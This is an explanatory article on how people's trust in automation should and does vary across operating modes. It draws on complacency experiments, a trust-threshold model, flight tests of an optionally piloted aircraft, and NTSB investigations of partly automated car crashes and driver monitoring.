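# Trust between people and automation in different modes of operation

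## What are the operating modes, and why do they call for different amounts of trust?

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. People work with it in cockpits, cars, ships, hospitals and control rooms, and increasingly in offices, where AI agents carry out long tasks under a person's supervision. Trusting automation means expecting it to do what is needed when the outcome is uncertain and matters. Psychologists and engineers study this trust because people tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they don't, and either tendency can do harm. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which supplied one of the field's two standard definitions of trust, opens with examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship ran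 aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

An operating mode is a recurring state of the joint work between a person and automation, marked by who is in control, how much time there is and what the person must do. An airline pilot may watch an autopilot through a long cruise, answer a collision warning, take back the controls for landing or deal with an engine fire, and each of these is a different mode. Automation rarely performs equally well in all modes, and the consequences of misjudging it vary even more. The level of trust that suits cruise can therefore be too low or too high ten minutes later, even if neither the pilot nor the aircraft has changed.

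### Trust and the behaviour that follows from it

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. They use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to switch it on, but not have time, or find that setting it up takes more effort than doing the job by hand. So a person who leaves automation off does not necessarily distrust it.

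The other standard definition, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman gave in 1995 for trust between people, treats trust as an intention, namely a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) argue in *Trust Us* that researchers have confused one another by using "trust" for both the expectation and the intention. Their example is a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour, but then stays on her usual road. If trust means only the expectation, she doesn't contradict herself, because she trusts the system to some degree but not enough to follow it on this journey.

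The behaviour comes in two forms. Reliance is leaving the automation to act, or doing nothing because it is silent. Compliance is doing what an alarm, recommendation or instruction from the automation calls for. A family that sleeps soundly because the smoke detector is quiet relies on it, and a family that leaves the house when it sounds complies with it. Lee and See take the distinction from a 2001 paper by Joachim Meyer, who found people more cautious with automation that announces a hazard than with automation that indicates all is well. (Many authors, Lee and See included, also use "reliance" loosely for any use of automation.)

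Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do in the present conditions. Overtrust is more trust than that capability warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less. Two other properties on their list matter for operating modes. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust tracks particular functions of the automation instead of the system as a whole, and temporal specificity is the degree to which it tracks changes from moment to moment. Someone whose trust is low in both has a single level of trust that changes slowly through the working day. This level may match the automation's average performance quite well and still be wrong in nearly every mode. People can distinguish between functions, at least in the laboratory. In process-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators'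 trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and they blame false alarms for much of this. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance, and leave the operator with whatever work remains.

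Overtrust often leads to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but these links do not always hold. A nurse who has little faith in an infusion pump may still leave it running unchecked because three other patients need her. She is misusing the pump without overtrusting it, so training her on the limits of infusion pumps would not address the cause, which is her workload.

In an influential 2015 review, Hoff and Bashir sorted the sources of trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which *Trust in automated vehicles* links to age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust applies to a particular occasion, such as overtaking in the rain, and depends on the driver's self-confidence, the road and the weather. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes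 its two parts as initial learned trust, which a person brings to the first use, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during the interaction. Citing earlier work, *Do you still trust me?* (Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2020) notes that disposition has the most influence before a person has used the system.

Dispositional trust hardly changes between cruise and landing, while situational trust can change within seconds. Learned trust probably causes the most trouble across modes. People build it mostly during routine operation, because they spend most of their time in it, and they may then apply that trust in a mode where they have rarely or never seen the automation act.

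### Five operating modes

| Operating mode | Who is in control | Time available | What the person does | What trust decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | The automation | Minutes to hours | Watches, often alongside other work | How often and how closely the person looks |
| Answering alarms and advice | Usually the person, who has the last word | Seconds for a collision warning, much longer for a medical recommendation | Judges whether to act on the signal | Whether the person complies, and how much checking comes first |
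| Handover | Control passes from one to the other | The time budget, often seconds | Works out what is happening and takes the controls, or gives them up | How ready the person is to take over, or how willing to let go |
| Emergency | Either, and sometimes nobody is sure | Very little | Acts with the automation, overrides it or lets it act | Who acts when nobody can check |
| Return to service after a failure | The person at first, then the automation under watch | Usually plenty | Decides how much work to give back | How soon the automation resumes, and under how much supervision |

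Engineers also use "mode" for the automation's own settings, such as an autopilot's altitude hold. An operating mode describes how a person and a machine work together, so the same autopilot setting may be active in several operating modes.

Trust is hard to observe during routine monitoring. A pilot whose trust is well calibrated and one who is complacent can look alike for months, because both do very little and differ only in what they would notice. An alarm reveals the operator's trust because it requires a response. Trust affects a handover before it begins, because how much the driver trusted the car determines whether she is looking at the road or at her phone when the takeover request arrives.

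In an emergency, a person with five seconds to act has no time to check the automation's output, so she has to act on what she already expects of it. If she had an hour, she could compare the output with other instruments and would need little trust to use it well.

An operator's trust may not fully recover when automation returns to service, even if the automation has become more reliable. Lee and See suggest that one reason is that an operator who has taken manual control cannot watch the automatic controller perform while it is switched off.

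The five modes are a working division, and they overlap in practice. An emergency often starts with an alarm and may contain two or three handovers. Some jobs never settle into one mode. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced British rail signallers for 90 minutes at workstations with Automatic Route Setting, a system that sets routes for timetabled trains and decides which of the late ones goes first. Signallers rarely switch it off entirely, except in extreme disruption. They mostly monitor it and occasionally step in briefly, by disabling it over one section of track or by setting a route before it does. Their posture showed how monitoring turns into readiness to take over. A signaller waiting for the right moment to intervene sat up with a hand on the trackerball and watched one spot on the screen, while one who was only gathering information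 sat up without touching the trackerball.

Balfe and colleagues class these brief interventions as disuse of the automation. That seems too harsh, because the system does not show which route it will set next, and a signaller who prevents a poor choice has not rejected anything useful. Whether an intervention counts as disuse depends on its drawbacks and on what it was likely to prevent.

### When to step in

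Suppose that stepping in costs *c*, in effort, delay or attention taken from other work, and that it prevents a loss *B* if the automation is about to fail. The person expects the automation to succeed with probability *r*, which stands for trust. Leaving the automation alone then carries an expected loss of (1 − *r*)*B*, and stepping in costs *c* whether or not the automation would have failed. Stepping in is the cheaper choice when

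(1 − *r*)*B* > *c*, which is the same as *r* < 1 − *c*/*B*.

The person should step in when trust falls below 1 − *c*/*B*, the trust threshold. Some invented numbers show how much this threshold can vary. Their units are arbitrary because only the ratio of *c* to *B* matters.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Cost of stepping in, *c* | Loss prevented, *B* | Trust threshold | With trust of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
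| Taxiing | 1 | 20 | 0.95 | Leave it to the automation |
| Landing | 1 | 1,000 | 0.999 | Step in |
| Emergency with an impaired crew | 50 | 1,000 | 0.95 | Leave it to the automation |

A pilot whose trust in the automation stays at 0.99 should leave it alone while taxiing and in the emergency, but fly the landing herself. The landing and the emergency have the same stakes, but the burden of stepping in is fifty times as great in the emergency, for example because the crew is short of oxygen and can barely manage the controls.

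The rule quantifies a proposal by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman that people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive, and go ahead when trust is greater. Wisniewski and colleagues infer from this that a person can judge the automation's reliability correctly and still make the wrong decision about using it, because she has misjudged the risk. In the rule, this means *r* is correct but *c* or *B* is wrong. A pilot who thinks landing is no more dangerous than taxiing will apply a threshold of 0.95 when it should be 0.999, and better calibration would not correct that error.

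Miscalibrated trust leads to a wrong decision only when the threshold for relying on the automation lies between the person's trust and the automation's true chance of success. The same overtrust can therefore affect a pilot's decision in one part of a flight but not in another. Suppose the automation succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but the pilot believes it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. During landing, where the threshold is 99.9 per cent, she steps in, as she would if she knew the true figure. During taxiing, where the threshold is 95 per cent, she leaves the automation running when she should step in.

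So far the rule has assumed that stepping in always works, which overstates the person's ability. If her chance of success is *m*, taking over has an expected loss of *c* + (1 − *m*)*B*, and the threshold falls from 1 − *c*/*B* to *m* − *c*/*B*. A pilot who gives herself a 98 per cent chance of a good landing in a strong crosswind has a threshold of 0.979, so trust of 0.99, which was too little before, is now enough to leave the landing to the automation.

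Lee and See report that operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to use manual control, while those with low self-confidence were more inclined to use the automatic controller. In a study of a car navigation aid, the system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Shortage of time has a similar effect on the threshold, since someone with ten seconds to work out what is going on is less likely to get it right, which lowers *m*.

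Showing that automation meets a high threshold also takes a lot of evidence. If every landing were an independent trial with the same chance of failure, it would take about 3,000 landings without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the automation succeeds more than 999 times in 1,000. For a threshold of 0.95, about 60 runs without a failure would be enough. A busy pilot could complete 60 taxi runs in a few weeks, but hardly any pilot experiences 60 emergencies. Trust in an emergency function therefore has to rest on certification, training and the maker's own tests rather than personal experience. This makes it harder to calibrate than trust in automated taxiing, even though the emergency threshold in the invented example is no higher.

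### Trust and threshold in flight tests

The IMPACTS homeostasis model, from Canada's defence research agency, also uses thresholds. IMPACTS stands for intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security, which are seven requirements for an AI system that works in a team with people. Homeostasis is how a body keeps its temperature within bounds, and the model is meant to keep trust within bounds in the same way.

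Hou (2024), in *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis*, describes the mechanism. Software estimates the operator's trust, starting from the person's disposition before the operation and adjusting as the situation changes. It separately estimates how much trust the system deserves. It then compares the two estimates and, if the result falls outside set limits, chooses a way to repair trust. For instance, when a robot arrives late because it has lost its GPS signal, its interface might display an apology, explain the loss and suggest manual control until the signal returns. Hou leaves the evaluation of a prototype to future work. The scheme rests on the strong assumption that software can measure an operator's trust accurately in real time.

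*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) applied the model to real flights. In this paper, the crew member intervenes when the threshold rises above their trust, so the threshold is closer to the one derived above than to the limits on Hou's comparator. The aircraft was a two-seat Quad City Challenger 2 that the Toronto company Ribbit had fitted with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land it. It could fly with or without a pilot on board, and either a safety pilot in the cockpit or a remote pilot at a ground station could take control. Between 2021 and 2023, the campaign gathered about 200 hours of data with the aircraft in motion, in summer and winter and in crosswinds up to its maximum demonstrated limit. Two test pilots and three test engineers supplied the trust and threshold levels on a scale from 0 to 1.

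Taxiing had a very low threshold, as expected at low speed on fixed taxiways, but the pilots still sometimes took over. The software accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot would, and a pilot who was there to test another phase of flight grew impatient. The engineers thought the same behaviour was correct. In terms of the rule, *c* had dropped below zero for the pilot because taking over saved him time. This puts the threshold above 1, so no amount of trust would have been enough to keep him from taking over.

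During the takeoff roll, the threshold rose steadily. Speed and vibration increased, and the crew had to watch the centreline, the engine, the remaining runway and the radio at the same time. The pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot. Just after lift-off, any sudden nose-down movement, even a safe and stable one, raised the pilots' stress and reduced their trust in the software. The threshold fell again once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure. This also fits the rule, because a software failure is less serious at that height.

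In cruise, the threshold stayed roughly constant while trust gradually rose to a higher level, as the software held its path more precisely than the test pilot and gave a smoother ride. The exception was stability testing, in which crews move an aircraft's controls back and forth at a range of frequencies, which feels something like a rollercoaster. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they flew these tests themselves than when the software did, although they knew that the software had finer control. This was undertrust if the software was as capable as they believed.

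The threshold rose fastest during landing, when it also reached its highest values, then fell back towards taxi levels after the aircraft had left the runway. All these phases consisted mostly of routine monitoring, so a single operating mode can evidently contain several thresholds. A crew member who trusts or distrusts "the autopilot" as a whole will therefore be wrong at some point.

The study's main weakness is that its five participants reconstructed the curves after the flights, which were meant to develop and demonstrate the aircraft. Nobody recorded trust or thresholds at the time. The participants worked from cockpit video, flight displays and engineering graphs, and their evidence included the number and timing of autopilot disengagements and the pilots' wary body language. Because interventions helped determine where they drew the two curves, the curves are not independent evidence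 that people intervene when the threshold passes their trust. Five participants is also a very small sample, and five of the seven authors worked for the company that built the software. The observations of behaviour, such as the hovering hand, the impatient taxiing and the reluctance during stability tests, are more reliable than any number on the scale. Wang and colleagues conclude that models of this kind cannot yet produce detailed quantitative predictions of trust.

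### Personal thresholds in a driving simulator

An experiment with drivers comes closer to a test, because it recorded ratings and behaviour as they happened. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, put 16 people in a simulator for one continuous drive through a city, with automation they could freely switch on and off. Construction zones made parts of the route harder. The automation never made a mistake, though the drivers did not know this. At certain junctions the simulation paused and the drivers rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100.

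The model gives each driver a personal threshold for trust, perceived risk and workload. It predicts that a driver will use the automation whenever her trust or workload is above its threshold, or her perceived risk is below its threshold. A trust rating of 60 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the driver's trust threshold. If that threshold is 50, the model predicts that she will use the automation. If it is 70, the model predicts that she will drive herself unless her perceived risk is low enough or her workload is high enough.

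For 13 of the 16 drivers, the model matched the state of the automation, on or off, more than 80 per cent of the time. That figure is less impressive because people who seldom or never use the switch are easy to predict. For four drivers, no predicted rating ever crossed a threshold, so the model predicted no change throughout, yet it still scored 90 per cent for one of them and 100 per cent for two. In a harder test, Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to the first half of a drive and predicted the second half, using the seven drivers whom the model had described best. Accuracy was above 80 per cent for four of them but fell to 41 and 36 per cent for two others. Personal thresholds look like a reasonable description of some drivers, but cars should not yet be designed to depend on them.

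The simulator model and the flight tests seem to conflict on workload. In the model, a heavy workload makes the driver more inclined to leave the automation on, but in the aircraft, a heavier workload during takeoff went with a higher threshold and a hand over the switch. Both results could be consistent with the rule. Workload from other tasks raises *c*, because taking over means dropping something else, and so it lowers the threshold. The workload of watching a dangerous manoeuvre comes with a larger *B*, which raises the threshold. The simulator is weak evidence on this point anyway, because its drivers had no second task. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest this is why workload affected only one driver's reliance.

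Trust and risk do not move separately, as the rule assumes they do. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) describes an experiment that gave people different information about the risks of an automated vehicle. The groups began with similar levels of general trust. Afterwards, those given high-risk information trusted the vehicle least, those given low-risk information trusted it most, and a control group fell in between. The difference in information accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in their ratings. Some of this effect may be reasonable, since information about a vehicle's risks can also be information about its reliability. But it means that an alarming situation can lower a person's trust while also raising the threshold, and someone who grabs the controls may be responding to the danger without having learned anything new about the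 automation.

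## How does trust fail during routine monitoring?

During routine operation, a person monitoring automation rarely has to decide anything except when to check it next, and trust affects that decision. Every hour without an error raises her trust a little, and every check that finds nothing wrong makes the next one seem less worthwhile. Meanwhile, her other tasks need attention, and she gives them the time she saves by checking less often. She may begin by checking the automation every minute and end up checking it every ten, and as long as it keeps working, she has no sign that ten minutes is too long.

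An operator who rarely checks the automation notices late or not at all when it fails without raising an alarm. This is the typical trust failure during routine monitoring. Infrequent checking also distorts what she learns about the automation, because a fault she never sees cannot lower her trust. If she checks rarely enough, she may come to believe that mediocre automation is nearly perfect.

Researchers call this pattern complacency. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, quote the definition that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System used to sort aircraft incidents: "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. The experiments suggest that complacency has more to do with how people divide their attention when they are busy than with a flaw of character.

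### The complacency experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. The 1992 report gives the set-up and results for 24 people. These participants used a simplified computer flight simulation with three tasks. They did two by hand, using a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window and switching pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The automation did the third, watching four gauges for faults.

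When a pointer moved away from its normal position, the automation usually turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. Sometimes it missed the fault, and a green "OK" light stayed on. The person then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults at unpredictable times.

In one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5 per cent) for half of the group and nine (56 per cent) for the other half. In the second group, the automation switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions. The experimenters told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed, but also that they should focus on the other two tasks.

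Both groups had been good at spotting faults when they watched the gauges without automation, and they did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes with it. But after 40 minutes, the group with variable reliability was catching more than 80 per cent of the faults the automation missed, while the group with constant reliability stayed at a low level. Over the whole experiment, the variable group averaged about 82 per cent and the constant group about 33 per cent. The gap was significant from the second ten-minute block onwards, according to the 1992 report, and began at about 20 minutes, according to the 1993 paper.

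For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched off the automated fault detection. The constant group did better than before but still worse than the variable group, even though the automation was now missing every fault.

The level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group, which surprised the experimenters. People whose automation missed seven faults in every block monitored about as badly as people whose automation missed two. Complacency can therefore develop without a long run free of errors, and a steady routine may be enough to cause it. Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and that repetition then reinforces this view. Such a view is less likely to form when the automation's performance keeps changing.

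The design of the task may also help explain why people did not become more wary of automation that missed almost half of the faults. A person who was busy with the fuel tanks could notice the red light each time the automation succeeded, but nothing drew her attention when it failed, so she could easily have thought it was catching nearly everything. The design cannot explain the gap between the groups, because the variable group's faults were just as inconspicuous.

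The 1993 paper's other main result is that the effect disappeared when people had nothing to do except watch the gauges. They then detected faults very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. So the people in the first experiment missed faults because they were also steering and managing fuel, not because they were unable to see them.

Automation that fails several times in ten minutes is much less reliable than anything in a modern cockpit, so it was unclear whether the result would carry over to rare failures. Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in 1996 with automation that failed only once in a half-hour session. Among people who had the other tasks to do, fewer noticed the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than when it came in the first ten. This experiment is closer to what a pilot faces, since a pilot may meet a particular failure once in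 a career. Its results are also harder to interpret, because each person had only one chance to notice the failure.

### Where the attention goes

In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency as a result of how people divide their attention between tasks. When an operator lets go of the joystick in a manual tracking task, the target drifts away at once, while an automated task usually carries on without her. Shifting attention to the manual task is sensible up to a point, and her trust in the automation helps determine how much she shifts. They also attributed automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough regard for other evidence, to this division of attention.

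The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and found that practice alone did not remove it. In routine operation, looking away usually does no harm, so experience gives staff little reason to keep watching.

Making the automation easier to see does not necessarily improve monitoring, because a person can have a gauge in front of them while thinking about another task, such as managing fuel. In the original experiments, the gauges were to one side of the central steering task, so people may not have looked that far. In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen. Their 12 participants still monitored poorly when the automation's reliability was constant, and still did better when it varied.

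Complacency and vigilance decline both lead to missed faults, but they are different. Vigilance decline is the drop in detection when someone watches for rare signals over a long period. Norman Mackworth established it during the Second World War, when the British air force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour, although they had no automation to trust and no other task to attend to. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans.

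Vigilance decline and complacency call for different remedies. A night-shift operator with one quiet display and nothing else to do is at risk of vigilance decline, and she may need shorter shifts or more breaks even if she knows exactly how reliable the automation is. An operator with three other jobs is at risk of complacency, and a break will not change how she divides her attention afterward. People can suffer from both problems, and the late failures in Molloy and Parasuraman's study could reflect growing trust, tiring attention or both.

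### When a missed fault is no sign of overtrust

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed fault does not by itself prove complacency. Anyone monitoring several things must look away from each of them some of the time, so even the best possible pattern of checking will miss some faults. To prove complacency, an investigator has to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that she looked less often. Moray and Inagaki also disliked the word itself, writing, "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes this passage with some sympathy.

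If a fault stays visible for 30 seconds and an operator glances at the display once every 60 seconds, she will catch half of all faults, because a glance catches only a fault that began in the previous 30 seconds. Whether she trusts the automation too much depends on what she would have to give up to look more often.

Suppose the automation misses one fault an hour on average, and each fault that the operator also misses does 240 units of harm. Suppose also that each glance has a 1 in 120 chance of catching a fault, so it prevents 2 units of harm on average. The first glance in a minute sets her other tasks back by 1 unit, because she can fit it into a pause. A second sets them back by 4 units, because it interrupts her. An operator who knows the true fault rate should therefore glance once a minute, and she will miss half of the faults that the automation misses, even though she doesn't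 overtrust it.

| What the operator believes | Apparent worth of a glance | Glances per minute | Share of faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automation misses one fault every three hours (overtrust) | 0.67 | 0 | None |
| It misses one fault an hour (correct) | 2 | 1 | Half |
| It misses three faults an hour (undertrust) | 6 | 2 | All |

The operator in this table who missed no faults trusts the automation too little. Her second glance saves 2 units by catching extra faults but takes 4 units away from her other work. A manager who judged these three people only by missed faults would draw the wrong conclusion about two of them.

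The same arithmetic shows roughly how often people checked the gauges in the complacency experiments, where a missed fault was visible for ten seconds. If people glanced at evenly spaced intervals and recognised a fault as soon as they saw it, they would have to look about every 12 seconds to catch 82 per cent of faults, and about every 30 seconds to catch 33 per cent. Moray and Inagaki could fairly ask why 30 seconds was too long, especially since the experimenters had told people to focus on the other tasks.

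Two details count against the idea that the constant group was just using its attention efficiently. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in steering or fuel management, so giving the gauges less attention did not measurably help the constant group with those tasks. Also, the people with the less reliable automation had seven faults to find in each block, which should have given them more reason to check often. With only 24 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit to the other tasks, but that benefit would have to outweigh a great many missed faults.

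*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a more formal test, which assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation of this kind. According to the model, the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. When applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty. This is evidence of complacency by a standard close to Moray and Inagaki's, although people can incur a higher penalty by checking too often as well as too rarely.

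### Partly automated driving

Partly automated cars have put millions of people in a similar position to the participants in these experiments. The automation steers and controls the speed, while the driver has to watch the road and take over whenever the automation cannot handle a situation. While investigating two fatal crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed research on how drivers behave in such cars. According to the board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), numerous studies have found that drivers do more unrelated things, such as using a phone, and look away from the road for longer at a time when the automation is on than when they drive themselves.

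Better automation seems to make this worse. One study in the review found that drivers did considerably more side activities with a manufacturer's later system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its earlier one. In a survey of owners of three manufacturers' systems, drivers in all three groups said they were more likely to do other things with the automation on, and thought this was safer than doing them while driving manually. Between 12 and 52 per cent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, although all three systems need constant supervision.

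Trust may not explain all of the difference in observed behaviour. Drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and if they choose quiet motorways, they may look away partly because the road is quiet. This is less of a problem for the survey, in which people reported what they believed.

The first of the two crashes happened in San Antonio, Texas, on the evening of 24 February 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph, and neither its driver nor the automation braked. The road was straight and lit, so the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another car had just swerved around the Honda.

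The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A gaze-tracking camera recorded the last five seconds. He looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. In the example above, three looks at the road in five seconds would count as very frequent checking. But that example assumes that one look is enough to recognise a fault, and his looks were too short for that.

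His expectations probably mattered as well. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watching brief clips of driving scenes missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time when only one scene in a hundred contained a hazard. Hardly any driver expects a stationary car on a nearly empty motorway at ten at night, with or without automation.

BlueCruise was unlikely to help with this hazard. Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down, at speeds above 65 mph, for vehicles that the sensors had never detected moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars and sudden braking is dangerous. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the separate emergency braking system to react in such conditions either. The owner's manual said that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph limit. Drivers would not have discovered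 the limit in ordinary driving, because the way a car slows for moving traffic does not show how it will respond to a stationary car.

The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted because he relied too much on the automation. It cited his pattern of glances, two earlier warnings about looking away, and evidence that he understood what BlueCruise could and could not do. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for overtrust is indirect. People also look at navigation screens when they drive manually, and no record shows what he expected the car to do.

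Overtrust is harder still to isolate in the second crash, which killed two people in Philadelphia eight days later. Another Mach-E on BlueCruise hit stationary cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit or more and thought she was probably using a phone. It listed overreliance as one of several factors that may have interacted. Alcohol and speed might have been enough to cause the crash even if she had not overtrusted the car.

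Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into another driver-assistance system in September 2026 after five similar crashes into stopped vehicles. Nobody has yet established whether driver inattention contributed.

Most drivers will never see such a failure. By the autumn of 2026, people had driven a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise, according to Dnistran in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. That figure shows how much uneventful experience drivers are learning from. Dividing the known deaths by it would not give a reliable death rate, because the count of crashes is incomplete. For example, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterwards, when the driver posted about it on an online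 forum.

### Remedies

One remedy is to give the task back to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with the same kind of flight simulation. During the first 40 minutes with automation, everyone detected few of its failures. Some participants then took over the gauges for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterward, they caught significantly more failures than people whose automation had run throughout. The remedy worked whether the experimenters gave the task back to everyone in a group or only to those who had been monitoring poorly.

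These brief returns to manual control may also do little harm to performance. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 18 people alternated between manual and automated control in ten-minute blocks, and a further six had no automation. Taking a task back did not make people significantly worse at it. The experiment did not measure whether they became better at noticing automation failures, and ten-minute blocks are too short to show how manual skill declines over months or years. Every return to manual control is also a handover, which carries its own risks, so a remedy that works for people monitoring gauges on a screen may be a poor idea for drivers at 75 mph.

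Training can include automation failures so that people do not first encounter one at work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. All of them knew that the aid could be wrong, but only half had seen it make mistakes in training. The experimenters recorded which readings people looked up before accepting a diagnosis and compared these with the readings needed to verify it, which provided the standard of adequate checking that Moray and Inagaki had called for. People who had seen the aid fail checked significantly more than the others, but they still did not check everything they should have.

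This suggests that a warning in an owner's manual will do little. It also fits the original complacency experiments. People in those experiments knew from the start that the automation was imperfect, but only those whose automation kept changing monitored it well.

Designers can also leave some of the work to the person. The NTSB cites research on cars that share the steering with the driver, so that a light touch on the wheel adjusts the car's position. These cars follow the centre of the lane less precisely, and drivers who can feel the imperfection stay more engaged. This only helps in systems that require hands on the wheel. Manufacturers also face a trade-off, since a car that wanders slightly will seem worse than its competitors on a test drive.

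Driver-attention monitoring watches the person instead. In the Mach-E, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. If she looks away from the road for five straight seconds, the car warns her, and if she ignores increasingly urgent warnings, it slows down. But a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer. The San Antonio driver received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. After the second warning, he looked back and forth between the screen and the road quickly enough to keep resetting the timer, and the system classified him as attentive in the final five seconds.

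In Philadelphia, the system recorded that the driver was looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds. Investigators asked a volunteer in a similar car to hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel and look at it. The system consistently classified him as looking at the road.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, already has a stricter standard. It asks for a warning after the driver looks away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for at least two seconds. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver spent 14 to 20 seconds of his last 30 looking away, so such a system would probably have warned him again unless a long enough look at the road had reset the count. A third warning might not have changed anything, since he had gone back to the screen after the first two. Euro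 NCAP's tests also require the system to detect a phone held high on the wheel.

In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new partly automated cars to have driver monitoring that adds up short glances and can tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at an object held in front of it. It made a similar recommendation to Ford. David Shepardson reported that Ford promised to seriously consider the recommendations, and that NHTSA had three pending investigations into Ford's BlueCruise. One of them covers 129,222 vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. The crashed cars ran BlueCruise 1.0 and the latest version is 1.4, so their behaviour is not a reliable guide to how a new Ford behaves.

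Even a camera that met the stricter standard would measure only where the driver is looking. It could not detect that a driver who constantly watches the road expects the car to brake for any hazard. The NTSB cites a 2018 study in which some drivers saw a hazard ahead but did not act because they expected the automation to respond.

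## How does trust fail when automation raises an alarm or gives advice?

Alarms and recommendations require a person to decide how to respond, unlike routine monitoring. Someone who trusts the automation too little may dismiss a correct signal, while someone who trusts it too much may act on a wrong one or assume that all is well because no signal has come. Studies of alarms have mostly dealt with too little trust, and studies of decision aids with too much.

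### Why reliance and compliance come apart

A light in a cockpit warns the pilot of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. Meyer used this example in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) to work out how people ought to respond to warnings. The pilot has to decide whether to comply with the light when it is on, and whether to rely on it and skip her own checks when it is off.

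If the light often comes on when there is no ice, she has reason to doubt it when it is lit. She can still trust it when it is dark, because a sensor that reacts to almost anything is unlikely to miss real ice. If the light sometimes stays dark while ice is forming, she has reason to check for ice herself when it is dark, but there may still be ice every time it is lit. Ideally, then, false alarms would weaken only her compliance, and missed events would weaken only her reliance.

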